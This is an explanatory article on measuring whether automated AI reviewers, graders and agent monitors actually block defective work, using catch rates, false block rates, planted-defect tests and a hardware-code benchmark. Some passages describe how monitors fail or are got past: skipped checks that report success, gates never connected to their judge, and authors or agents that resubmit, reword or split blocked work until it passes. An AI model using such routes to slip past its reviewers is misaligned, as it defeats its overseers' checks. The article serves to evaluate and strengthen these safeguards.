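# How to measure whether automated AI reviewers block anything

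## What automated reviewers are and what it takes to block

An automated reviewer is a language model that reads a piece of work, or an action that another program proposes to take, and returns a verdict on it. Software teams use them to check code before it enters a product, and researchers use them to grade other models' answers. Companies that build AI agents (systems in which a model carries out a task by itself, running commands and editing files) use them to decide whether an agent may take a risky step. By March 2026, GitHub's AI assistant Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the code-hosting site, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

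A defect is anything a reviewer is meant to stop, such as a bug, a wrong answer or a dangerous command. A reviewer protects against defects only if its verdicts differ between good and bad work, and only if a negative verdict actually blocks the work. Statistics can show whether the first condition holds, but the second depends on permissions and settings, and is easy to overlook when the reviewer writes intelligent comments. A reviewer that rejects sound work also wastes its users' time and gives them a reason to ignore it.

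### Three kinds of reviewer

Code review on GitHub starts with a branch, where a developer can change the code without affecting the main version. When the changes are ready, the developer opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. Before the merge makes the changes part of the project, colleagues read them, automated tests run, and Copilot may leave a review. In one example GitHub published, the code retried a request whenever a server responded that it was receiving too many. Copilot commented that the loop could run for ever and suggested limiting the number of retries.

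The second kind of reviewer is a grader, which researchers call an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes it as a model that applies criteria or a rubric to another model's output, faster and more cheaply than human graders could. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs by students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Some feedback was invalid because it proposed a wrong fix or referred to parts of the program that did not exist. Human experts supplied the correct labels for feedback from six of the models, and five of those six took them an estimated 200 hours, which is why an automatic judge is appealing.

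A monitor reviews an agent's actions instead of its finished work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and what it can reach on the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that can replace the person who would otherwise approve a step outside the sandbox. If the second agent refuses, Codex must find a safer way or stop and ask the user.

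When a monitor refuses an action, the refusal holds up the action immediately. A failing mark from a grader may not hold up anything, because many evaluations only average the marks. In those evaluations, a lax grader makes the result wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge that marks every answer correct produces a perfect score whatever the true accuracy is. Code reviewers fall between these cases, and what they can stop depends on how a team has set them up.

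### Comment, approve, block

GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions a reviewer can make. "Comment" leaves feedback without taking a position, "Approve" signals that the changes are ready to merge, and "Request changes" asks the author to fix something first. Whether a review can block a merge depends on the project's rules. If a project requires approvals, a pull request needs a set number of approving reviews before anyone can merge it. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* calls a request for changes "purely informational" unless the project has a rule that requires pull requests. Under that rule, a request for changes from someone with write access blocks the merge until the same person approves.

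Even then, a human can override the block by deciding to let the work through despite it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, anyone with write permission can dismiss the blocking review if the reviewer is unavailable, and by default the rules do not apply to administrators. For measurement, then, a block is a verdict that stops the work from going forward unless someone changes the work or overrides the verdict.

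By default, Copilot only comments. Since 1 September 2026, each of its reviews has also included an approval assessment, which states whether Copilot considers the pull request ready to approve. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the assessment alone does not count towards a merge. Administrators can also let Copilot submit approvals, which count towards the required-approvals rule as a colleague's would. This setting is off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single project, and can limit it to certain file paths. An approval lapses if the author adds new changes after it.

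According to GitHub's current instructions, Copilot does not leave a "Request changes" review by default. The instructions describe a setting that lets it approve, but none that lets it request changes. GitHub's feature update of 17 November 2026, *Copilot code review* (2026), added detection of exposed passwords and keys and an automatic choice of how deeply to review, but no way for Copilot to request changes.

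If the approval requirement stays the same, a reviewer that can approve changes but not reject them can only make merging easier. In a project that requires one approval, turning on the setting lets a change merge on Copilot's approval alone, perhaps with no reader but its author. A change that Copilot doesn't approve still needs a colleague's approval, as every change did before, so the setting cannot stop anything a colleague is willing to approve. A team can give a withheld approval some effect by requiring two approvals, so that a change needs one colleague's approval if Copilot approves it and two if it doesn't. A withheld approval can also hold up a very small team, because GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests.

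Copilot's own block rate is therefore zero, however many bugs it notices. GitHub reported in March 2026 that Copilot gave "actionable feedback" in 71% of its reviews and made no comments in the other 29%. The 71% is a rate of commenting, not blocking. An outsider could usefully count how often the assessment rated a defective pull request as not ready, and how often people merged it anyway.

Copilot's comments can also hold up a merge if the project requires every comment to be resolved first. But a person can resolve a comment with a click, without changing the code, so this rule ensures little more than that someone acknowledges the comment.

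Other products give their reviewers different powers. CodeRabbit's AI code reviewer has a setting, off by default, that makes it both approve and request changes. The AI company Anthropic has a reviewer that posts findings without approving or requesting changes. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, it always reports a "neutral" result to GitHub, so it never prevents a merge. A team can, however, write its own check that reads the number of serious findings and fails if there are any. A separate product, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, handles approval. Its policy file sets how many people must approve a change to a given part of the code and where the company's model, Claude, may approve.

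### The basic quantities

Suppose that a reviewer with the power to block has judged 100 items, and that someone has since established which of them were defective.

| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of submitted items that are defective, here 20%. The block rate is the share of all items that the reviewer blocks, here 18%. Neither rate measures whether the reviewer blocked the right items, so we also need the rates within each row. The catch rate is the share of defective items that the reviewer blocks, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The remaining 30% is the miss rate. The false block rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer blocks, here 4 out of 80, or 5%.

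Discrimination is the catch rate minus the false block rate, here 65 percentage points. Statisticians call it Youden's J, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is the right basis for choosing between model judges. It ranges from −1 to 1. At zero the reviewer does no better than random guessing, and below zero reversing its verdicts would make it better than guessing. A change in the base rate does not by itself change discrimination, because each of the two rates is calculated from only one row of the table. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can change with the base rate. A reviewer that approved all 100 items above would be 80% accurate but have a discrimination of zero.

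Collot and colleagues give a real case in which accuracy and discrimination disagree. Two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained one. The first caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15% of the acceptable responses; the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has higher discrimination (0.61 to 0.49). Collot and colleagues prefer the first, which makes sense for their purpose of comparing how often different models break the rules. Someone installing a gate might hesitate, because the first judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm.

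The threshold is how much evidence of a defect the reviewer needs before it blocks. If the reviewer in the table needed less evidence, it might block 18 of the 20 defective items and 20 of the 80 sound ones, raising its catch rate to 90% and its false block rate to 25%. Discrimination would still be 65 points, but developers would find the tool very different to use. If it needed much more evidence, it might block only 5 defective items and no sound ones, and discrimination would fall to 25 points. Its ability to tell good work from bad is the same in each case. The ROC curve shows that ability as a whole by plotting the catch rate against the false block rate at every possible threshold. Discrimination at a given threshold is the height of the curve above the diagonal line that represents guessing. CodeRabbit's customers can adjust a similar threshold. By default, any finding that calls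 for action blocks approval, whatever its severity, but a team that wants a more lenient reviewer can limit blocking to findings rated "major" or worse, or to "critical" ones alone.

Research papers differ in which result they call "positive". In medical testing a positive result means that the test has found the disease. Collot and colleagues follow that usage in the example above, where the violation is the positive case and the "true positive rate" is the catch rate. Jain and colleagues treat valid feedback as positive, so their true positive rate is the share of valid feedback that the judge accepts, and their "true negative rate" is the catch rate. They report true positive rates above 96% for most of their judges and true negative rates typically below 25%. A reader who mistook the first figure for a catch rate would conclude that the judges missed almost nothing, when they typically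 let through more than three-quarters of the bad feedback. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also treats the correct answer as the positive case, so its "specificity" is the catch rate. Discrimination is the same under either convention.

### Rubber stamps and their look-alikes

A rubber stamp is a reviewer that is nearly as likely to approve defective work as sound work. In the table's terms, its catch rate is barely higher than its false block rate. The definition depends on how much information an approval carries, not on how often the reviewer approves. Strictly, it includes a reviewer that blocks half of all work at random, though the rubber stamps people worry about in practice approve almost everything. Because "nearly" has no exact threshold, it is better to report the discrimination figure than to argue over the label.

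A high approval rate alone does not show that a reviewer is a rubber stamp. Suppose two reviewers each approve 92 of the 100 items in the example. The first blocks 8 of the 20 defective items and no sound ones. It is lenient, since it misses 12 defects, but every block is correct and its discrimination is 40 points. The second blocks 2 defective items and 6 sound ones. It is a rubber stamp, because its catch rate of 10% is barely higher than its false block rate of 7.5%. Lowering the threshold for blocking may help the lenient reviewer catch more defects, but it will mostly make the rubber stamp block more sound work.

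Even a capable reviewer can be a rubber stamp as a gate if it blocks only when nearly certain of catastrophe. It may then stop one defect in a hundred, so its approval gives a reader almost no information, however many defects the model could have detected. Its comments or risk scores may still be informative, so they are worth keeping and testing separately from the verdict.

A reviewer may also approve everything because everything it sees is good. If none of the 100 items is defective, the catch rate is zero divided by zero, and further approvals won't reveal it. Few real streams of work are that clean, but some have so few defects that the catch rate is hard to measure. Only about 7.5% of the feedback that Jain and colleagues had experts label was invalid, so a sample of 100 would contain only seven or eight invalid items for the judge to catch.

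An automated reviewer may also let changes through because it didn't run. When Anthropic's code reviewer fails or runs out of time, it still reports a neutral result to GitHub and the merge can proceed; when the customer's monthly budget is used up, it skips the review and posts a notice. GitHub's *Status checks* warns that a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not prevent a merge, even when the check is required. CodeRabbit withholds approval when a review fails or the customer's credits run out, but customers can choose to have it approve pull requests it skipped on purpose, such as those that were too large. A count of merged changes makes these cases look like leniency, and a better model would not fix them. A reviewer can also run but skip part of a change. GitHub excludes some kinds of file from Copilot's reviews, including those that list the outside software a project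 depends on, so a defect in such a file passes without a verdict. A catch rate for the model should count only work that it read, while a catch rate for the whole safeguard should count the rest as misses.

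## What a block rate can and cannot show

A block rate is the easiest figure to collect about a reviewer, because anyone with a log of its verdicts can count the blocks. But the count mixes correct blocks with false ones. Defective items make up a share of submissions equal to the base rate, and the reviewer blocks them at its catch rate. It blocks the remaining items, which are sound, at its false block rate. Adding the two groups gives an identity:

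block rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false block rate

For the reviewer that judged 100 items and blocked 18, the block rate is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.18. Epidemiologists use the same identity for imperfect medical tests. In *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, the share of subjects who test positive replaces the block rate, and prevalence replaces the base rate.

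### One equation, three unknowns

Someone who knows only the block rate has one equation and three unknowns. Very different reviewers can all block 18% of what they receive:

| Base rate | Catch rate | False block rate | Kind of reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 100% | 0% | Perfect |
| 20% | 70% | 5% | Useful but fallible |
| 50% | 36% | 0% | Lenient: misses most defects |
| 50% | 18% | 18% | Blocks at random |
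| 5% | 75% | 15% | Catches most defects, but most blocks are false |

The block rate puts an upper limit on the catch rate once the base rate has been measured separately, for example by having humans check a random sample of submissions. Correct blocks cannot outnumber all blocks, so the catch rate is at most the block rate divided by the base rate. If 10% of submissions are defective and the reviewer blocks 3% of all submissions, it catches at most 30% of the defective ones, and it reaches 30% only if every block is correct. If the block rate equals or exceeds the base rate, the limit is 100% or more and doesn't narrow the possible catch rates.

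A block rate can also show that a reviewer blocks too much. If it blocks 30% of submissions when only 10% are defective, at least 20 in every 100 submissions are sound but blocked. That is at least 20 of the 90 sound ones, so the false block rate is at least 22%. Without a base rate, we know only that the block rate lies between the catch rate and the false block rate, because it is a weighted average of the two. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that is positive for 30% of people. If the test wrongly flags fewer than 30% of healthy people, it must detect at least 30% of sick people.

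Two reviewers can have the same block rate, on items with the same base rate of defects, and still differ greatly in how well they detect defects. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 items are defective. Reviewer A catches 80% of the defective items and falsely blocks 0.5% of the sound ones, so it blocks 160 defective items and 49 sound ones. Reviewer B blocks 209 items at random, which gives it the same block rate, but only about 4 of those items would be defective on average.

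| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items blocked | 160 | 4 |
| Sound items blocked | 49 | 205 |
| All items blocked | 209 | 209 |
| Defective items approved | 40 | 196 |
| Defective share of approved items | 0.4% | 2.0% |

B's approval is no evidence of quality, because the work it approves is as defective as the work it receives. Work that A approves is about a fifth as likely to be defective as the work it receives. Reading 20 blocked items from each reviewer would probably be enough to tell them apart, since about 15 of A's would be defective and probably none or one of B's. Finding out how many defects got through would still require an audit of approved items.

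Both reviewers block about 2% of items when 2% are defective, so a block rate that matches the base rate is not evidence of accuracy either, because wrong approvals and wrong blocks can cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether titles recommended by other models were in a catalogue. The judge wrongly accepted 8 titles and wrongly rejected 16, but these 24 errors shifted the measured rate by only four percentage points.

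### When a reviewer has blocked nothing

A reviewer that has never blocked anything may still have a true block rate above zero. If that rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no blocks in *n* independent items is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* items without a block, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If a reviewer blocks none of 300 items, for example, one can be 95% confident that its block rate is below about 1%.

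If the team also knows that 5% of the items are defective, the earlier 1% limit puts the catch rate below about 1% ÷ 5% = 20%. The 300 items contain about 15 defects, all of which the reviewer missed, so the rule of three gives the same limit, 3/15 = 20%. The exact limit is 18%, because the rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples. If the team doesn't know the defect rate, the record sets no limit on the catch rate, because the items may have contained no defects.

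Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell its main example and criticise the rule in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In the example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists use in scans, and none has a serious reaction. Under the rule, the risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's 0.15%. Winkler and colleagues object that doctors already know something about such agents. When they start from a belief centred on the old risk and update it with the 167 patients, the corresponding upper limit is 0.11%. A team with good earlier evidence about its reviewer should likewise use it.

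Winkler and colleagues also warn that an upper limit isn't always the cautious choice. Assuming the highest plausible rate is cautious for a drug reaction but optimistic for a catch rate. Here, 20% is the highest catch rate consistent with the data, so it is sensible to plan for a lower one. The rule also requires independent trials, and 300 near-copies of the same change provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated changes.

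*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a gate that checked an AI agent taking food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The gate's block rate was zero across 100 simulated conversations, but human review of the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. The rule of three puts the gate's catch rate for such defects below about 13%. The human count is probably too low. When two people independently labelled another sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed.

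The gate blocked nothing because its designers had not connected it to the model judge that scored the quality of each conversation. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the same gate failed 121, a block rate of 32%, all because the agent gave no response. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the judge noted a problem. Quality never affected the gate's decisions, so the fall in the block rate from 32% to zero does not show that the gate became less strict about quality.

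### Working back to the base rate

If a team knows how often its reviewer errs in each direction, it can run the identity backwards to find how much of the submitted work is defective:

base rate = (block rate − false block rate) ÷ (catch rate − false block rate)

The denominator is the reviewer's discrimination. In the example of 100 items, (0.18 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65 recovers the base rate of 20%. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gives this correction and shows that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

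Edwards and colleagues correct for test errors in data from 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test detects about 94% of infections and wrongly flags about 3% of uninfected people. Correcting for both errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, because many of the positives are probably false. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

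The correction fails when discrimination is zero, because the block rate then stays the same whatever the base rate is, and the formula divides by zero. The lower the discrimination, the more the correction magnifies errors in the block rate. An error of one point shifts the estimated base rate by about 1.5 points when discrimination is 65 points, and by 20 points when it is 5. According to Edwards and colleagues, Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance. By that standard, a reviewer with zero discrimination isn't a test.

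Since 2025, researchers have used the correction on scores that model judges give. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This judge gives a score of 60% to a model that is right half the time, and only 87% to one that is right 95% of the time. To correct such scores, evaluators have people label a sample of answers, called a calibration set, and use it to estimate the judge's two error rates. In one setting with this judge, evaluators needed about 200 labelled answers to narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points.

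The researchers tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models, but the intervals were still wide, at 18 to 27 percentage points on average. For all seven judges tested on these data, the human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected judge did. On an easier benchmark, the judge was worth using. A team with human labels for a sample of its submissions should therefore compare both estimates before trusting the corrected one.

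The effect of the correction depends on the raw rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The model identified 87.1% of the matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. With those error rates, the formula turns a raw rate of 5% into about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged. False alarms make up most of the raw rate when real cases are rare, as defects often are in code review.

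If the error rates are estimated from too few labels, the corrected rate can be impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue were below zero because the judge's error rate on titles outside the catalogue was estimated from only three examples. A result below zero or above 100% means that no base rate could produce the observed block rate under the assumed error rates. Such a result is obviously wrong, but an estimate within the possible range can be just as unreliable and still look plausible.

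Even a large calibration set can mislead if the error rates differ between kinds of work. The correction still works when the base rate changes, but *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and similar papers assume that the two error rates are the same in the labelled sample and the new data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models' answers to biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had a discrimination of 38 points on one model's answers and only 9 on the other's, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reusing one model's calibration for the other could reverse the result, with apparent confidence that the better model was worse. A team takes the same risk if it measures its reviewer on human-written code and then applies the correction to code written by AI agents.

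If a gate blocks nothing, the correction gives zero or a negative number, however many defects there are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero block rate cannot bound the true defect rate without independent human data. That is right for their gate, whose catch rate was near zero, but not for a reviewer that tests have shown can catch defects. If a reviewer caught 80% of defects in tests and then blocks none of 300 similar items, the defect rate is probably below about 1% ÷ 80%, or 1.25%.

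### Verdicts that cannot change a decision

A reviewer can accurately distinguish good work from bad and still have no practical value. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard defined the value of a piece of information as the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. That difference is zero "if you will not change your decision" (*Value-of-Information*, a Stanford teaching slide).

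To calculate it for reviewers A and B, suppose that a team loses 20 hours to each missed defect and one hour to each false block, ignoring the time repairs take. Without a reviewer, the team does best by approving everything, which loses 200 × 20 = 4,000 hours, whereas blocking everything would lose 9,800. With A, the team loses 40 × 20 hours to missed defects and 49 hours to false blocks, or 849 in total. A's verdicts therefore save 3,151 hours, before subtracting the cost of the reviews.

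The team loses about 4,120 hours if it obeys B, more than it would lose with no reviewer. It would do better to ignore B, so B's verdicts are worth nothing. Free information also cannot make anyone worse off, according to the Stanford slide, which assumes that people can ignore it. A mandatory gate removes that option, so a useless reviewer can do harm.

The ordering agent's judge had the opposite problem. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned order confirmations or cart contents. Its scoring form had no category for either, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". None of the notes could affect the gate, so they blocked nothing, although an engineer who read them could have found real bugs. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate, but have not yet tested how many more defects that would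 stop.

A reviewer that has never blocked anything may still be valuable, just as a smoke alarm is worth having in a house that has never had a fire, provided smoke would set it off and someone would respond. To judge such a reviewer, we need to know whether any submission would make it block and whether the block would hold.

### Could a check deter without blocking?

A defender of a silent reviewer may argue that few defects reach it because authors take more care when they expect a check. Expecting a check can indeed change behaviour. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2005) reports a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. In some villages, officials learned that the chance of a government audit had risen from 4% to 100%, and missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points. *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits*,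 a research summary from J-PAL, a network that runs such experiments, reports that people and firms comply better with tax rules when they face a risk of audit.

Olken could detect the effect because he had a base rate measured separately from the auditors' findings. Independent engineers estimated the prices and quantities of everything that went into each road, and he compared their estimates with the villages' accounts. A block rate alone cannot show whether deterrence has reduced defects. If deterrence halved the defects that reach reviewer A, from 2% to 1% of submissions, A's block rate would fall from 2.1% to 1.3%. It would fall just as far if defects stayed at 2% and A's catch rate dropped from 80% to 40%.

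To show deterrence, a team could randomly choose which authors to tell that a reviewer will check their work. People who don't know who was told would then look for defects in each author's first submission. Fewer defects in the informed group would be evidence of deterrence, even if the reviewer never blocked anything. The team should count all the defects that matter, not only those the reviewer checks for. In Olken's experiment, more participation by villagers in monitoring reduced missing wages but not missing materials. It had little effect overall because materials made up three-quarters of the spending.

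The experiment should also run long enough for authors to learn how the reviewer behaves. The officials in Olken's study were certain to be audited, whereas developers who see hundreds of approvals and no blocks have little reason to remain careful. An AI agent that keeps no memory between tasks can respond to the check only if its instructions or training make it do so. Deterrence also cannot justify a lack of blocks when defects keep arriving. The ordering agent's gate neither blocked nor prevented the 23 defects that human review confirmed.

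### What resubmission does

The figures so far assume that each item gets one verdict. In practice, an author can often resubmit blocked work, and an AI agent can do so within seconds. If the reviewer misses a defect with probability *m* each time, and its verdicts are independent, the chance that the defect passes at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ. With a miss rate of 20%, that is 49% after three tries and 89% after ten.

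Resubmission also distorts the block rate. Suppose authors resubmit every item reviewer A blocks, unchanged, for up to three tries in all. The 200 defective items then produce 488 submissions and about 390 blocks, and the sound items add about 49 more. A looks stricter because its block rate per submission rises from 2.1% to 4.3%, but the number of defects that reach users also rises, from 40 to about 98. Counting each item once, by its final outcome, avoids this mistake.

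Real verdicts are not independent, because the same model reading the same work tends to miss the same things. Some defects are harder for it than others or fall outside the material it reads. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the judge was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than faults that required comparing several turns. One customer asked for the price of a coffee, asked two questions about caffeine and strength, and then told the agent to confirm the order. A judge that scores only the last reply cannot check what "the order" refers to, however often it runs. Repeated runs of one model on RTLReviewBench, a benchmark for reviewers of hardware code, measure more directly how often its misses repeat.

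For unchanged work, this dependence makes resubmission less dangerous. In the extreme case, a reviewer with a 20% miss rate always misses the same fifth of defects, so three tries let through 20% of them instead of the 49% expected if verdicts were independent. But it also undermines the obvious remedy of requiring several approvals from the same model. Requiring three approvals would let through only 0.8% of defects if verdicts were independent, but 20% if the misses repeat exactly.

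Authors rarely resubmit work unchanged, and a reviewer that explains its blocks tells them what to change. If an author repairs the defect, the block has worked. But a person or agent that only needs an approval may instead reword the description, split the change into parts or remove whatever drew the objection. The chance of getting a defect through can then rise above 49%, because the author learns from each block.

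## Tests with planted defects

A team can measure its reviewer's catch rate by planting known defects among the items and counting how many the reviewer blocks. The team can measure the false block rate in the same test by including work it knows to be sound and counting how much of that is blocked. It doesn't need to know the base rate for either measurement.

### Seeded errors and false threats

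Programmers planted errors long before models reviewed code. A guide to software testing from the US National Bureau of Standards describes a method that Harlan Mills published in 1972 for estimating how many errors a program contains. The tester adds *S* known errors to the program and runs the usual tests, which find *K* of the seeded errors and *I* of the original ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the original number of errors, *E*, is about

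E = I × S ÷ K

Suppose the tests find 40 of 50 seeded errors and 20 original ones. If they catch original errors at the same 80% rate, the program had about 25, of which 5 remain. But if they catch only 40% of original errors, the program had 50, and 30 remain. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely the seeded errors resemble the original ones.

Mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward introduced in 1978, uses planted errors to judge the tests instead of the program. It involves making many copies of a program, each with one small change, and checking whether the tests give different results on the copies and the original. Its inventors conjectured that tests good enough to expose these simple errors would also expose subtler ones. According to the Bureau's guide, nobody can prove this conjecture, so researchers have to check it on many programs.

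Many countries require airports to use a system that inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag during ordinary screening, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). A screener who spots the item learns immediately that it was artificial. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

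### How to run the test

The same idea works for an automated reviewer, whether the defects are bugs, wrong answers or, as in a study by Anthropic, dangerous commands.

1. Choose the types of defect from real failures, such as bugs that reached users or mistakes by the AI agents whose work the reviewer will read. Include things left out as well as things done wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models caught planted insertions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. Chen and colleagues argue that a reviewer can question only what it can name. A test for code reviewers might therefore delete a permission check in one item and add a faulty one in another.

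2. Pair each defective item with a sound twin that does the same job. A reviewer that reacts to the difficulty of the task or the style of the writing will tend to block both twins, and its false block rate will reveal the problem.

3. Hide which twin is which. Remove telltale comments and file names, shuffle the order, and show the reviewer one twin at a time, in separate conversations.

4. Submit the items through the normal route, with the usual permissions, time limits and excluded files. Sending the text straight to the model would hide gaps such as the kinds of file that GitHub keeps out of Copilot's reviews. The team also needs a way to remove any planted defect that the reviewer approves before it reaches users.

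5. Score both errors. Count only blocks as catches, and record critical comments separately.

6. Check that the stated reason names the planted defect. A reviewer that objects to something else may have blocked the item by luck, and its author could "fix" the wrong thing.

7. Audit the labels, because a supposedly defective item may be sound and its twin may contain a defect that nobody planted. Include items that the reviewer seemed to get right, since an audit of its apparent errors alone can only improve its score.

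### How many defects to plant

If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted defects, its measured catch rate is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%. If it catches 20 of 20, its true catch rate could still be as low as 83%. A test needs roughly 250 defects to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side of 80%.

A small test can still expose a reviewer that approves almost everything. If a reviewer catches 2 of 20 planted defects, its catch rate is at most about 32%, which may be all a team needs to know. But 20 defect-free counterparts are too few to show that a reviewer's false block rate is tolerable, because a reviewer that blocks none of them could still have a false block rate of up to 17%.

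The defects should also vary, because planting one type of bug in 50 places mostly measures how well the reviewer catches that type. A team comparing two reviewers learns more from a given number of defects if both reviewers see the same items, because it can then examine the items on which they disagree.

### RTLReviewBench

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) applies most of these steps to hardware code written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. However, the models received the code directly, not through a working review system. Each of the 114 designs has a written specification and two modules (self-contained blocks of code), one that passes its tests in a simulator and one with a bug that makes it fail. In 97 pairs the bug is a real mistake by an AI code generator, and in the other 17 an engineer inserted it. The model reads the specification and one module, then returns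 a verdict, a confidence score and a short reason.

Mahmud tested 12 models. These six cover the range:

| Model | Catch rate | False block rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 95 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% | 94 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 87 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 68 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 39 points |
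| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 32 points |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false block rates ran from 2% to 59%. In total, the models blocked sound modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. None of the models approved everything by default, and most of the weaker ones blocked too much instead. GPT-4.1 would rank above Claude Haiku 5.5 on catch rate alone, but GPT-4.1 blocked 179 of the 228 modules, and the test could detect its false blocks only because it included sound twins of the buggy modules.

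With 114 bugs, the test is too small to rank the leading models by how many they miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none, so its true miss rate could be as high as 3.2%. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The differences in false blocks are far too large to be due to chance.

Mahmud read the false blocks and found three recurring causes. Some models misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those on how many bits a result can hold. Others invented requirements that the specification did not contain, or rejected legal constructs from a newer version of the language. On one design, all 12 models blocked the supposedly sound module, and the block was justified because the module did not match its specification.

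### Real bugs, artificial bugs and faulty labels

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also tested an artificial bug made by a single small change, as in mutation testing. The 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) but the artificial one in only 9 of 504 (1.8%). Without Llama 3.3 70B, which missed 9 real bugs and 4 artificial ones, the gap is still 19 to 5. The size of the gap is less certain because the 504 reviews cover only 42 different real bugs, but ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that a change such as a swapped operator is easier to notice than a bug written by a model, which sits in code generated to look right.

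Detection also varied with the type of artificial bug. In the full set of 50 artificial bugs, the models missed swapped conditional branches in 6 of 120 cases and replaced logical operators in none of 132. A team could therefore raise its reviewer's score by planting more of the bugs that are easier to catch.

Faulty labels distorted the results even more. In six of the benchmark's original 120 pairs, the "buggy" module was logically sound and failed its tests only because of quirks in the simulation, such as a built-in delay that made its output arrive late. The scoring counted each correct approval of these modules as a miss. The six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Including them raised Claude Haiku 5.5's miss rate from 3.5% to 8.3%.

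Three of the six also made the models appear to have a blind spot that they did not have. Most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, but all of those apparent misses came from the modules with delays. Nine of the 12 models missed none of the generator's other bugs. When a reviewer appears to fail on one type of defect, it is worth checking that the defects are real before retraining or replacing the reviewer.

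### Reasoning first, repeated runs and explanations

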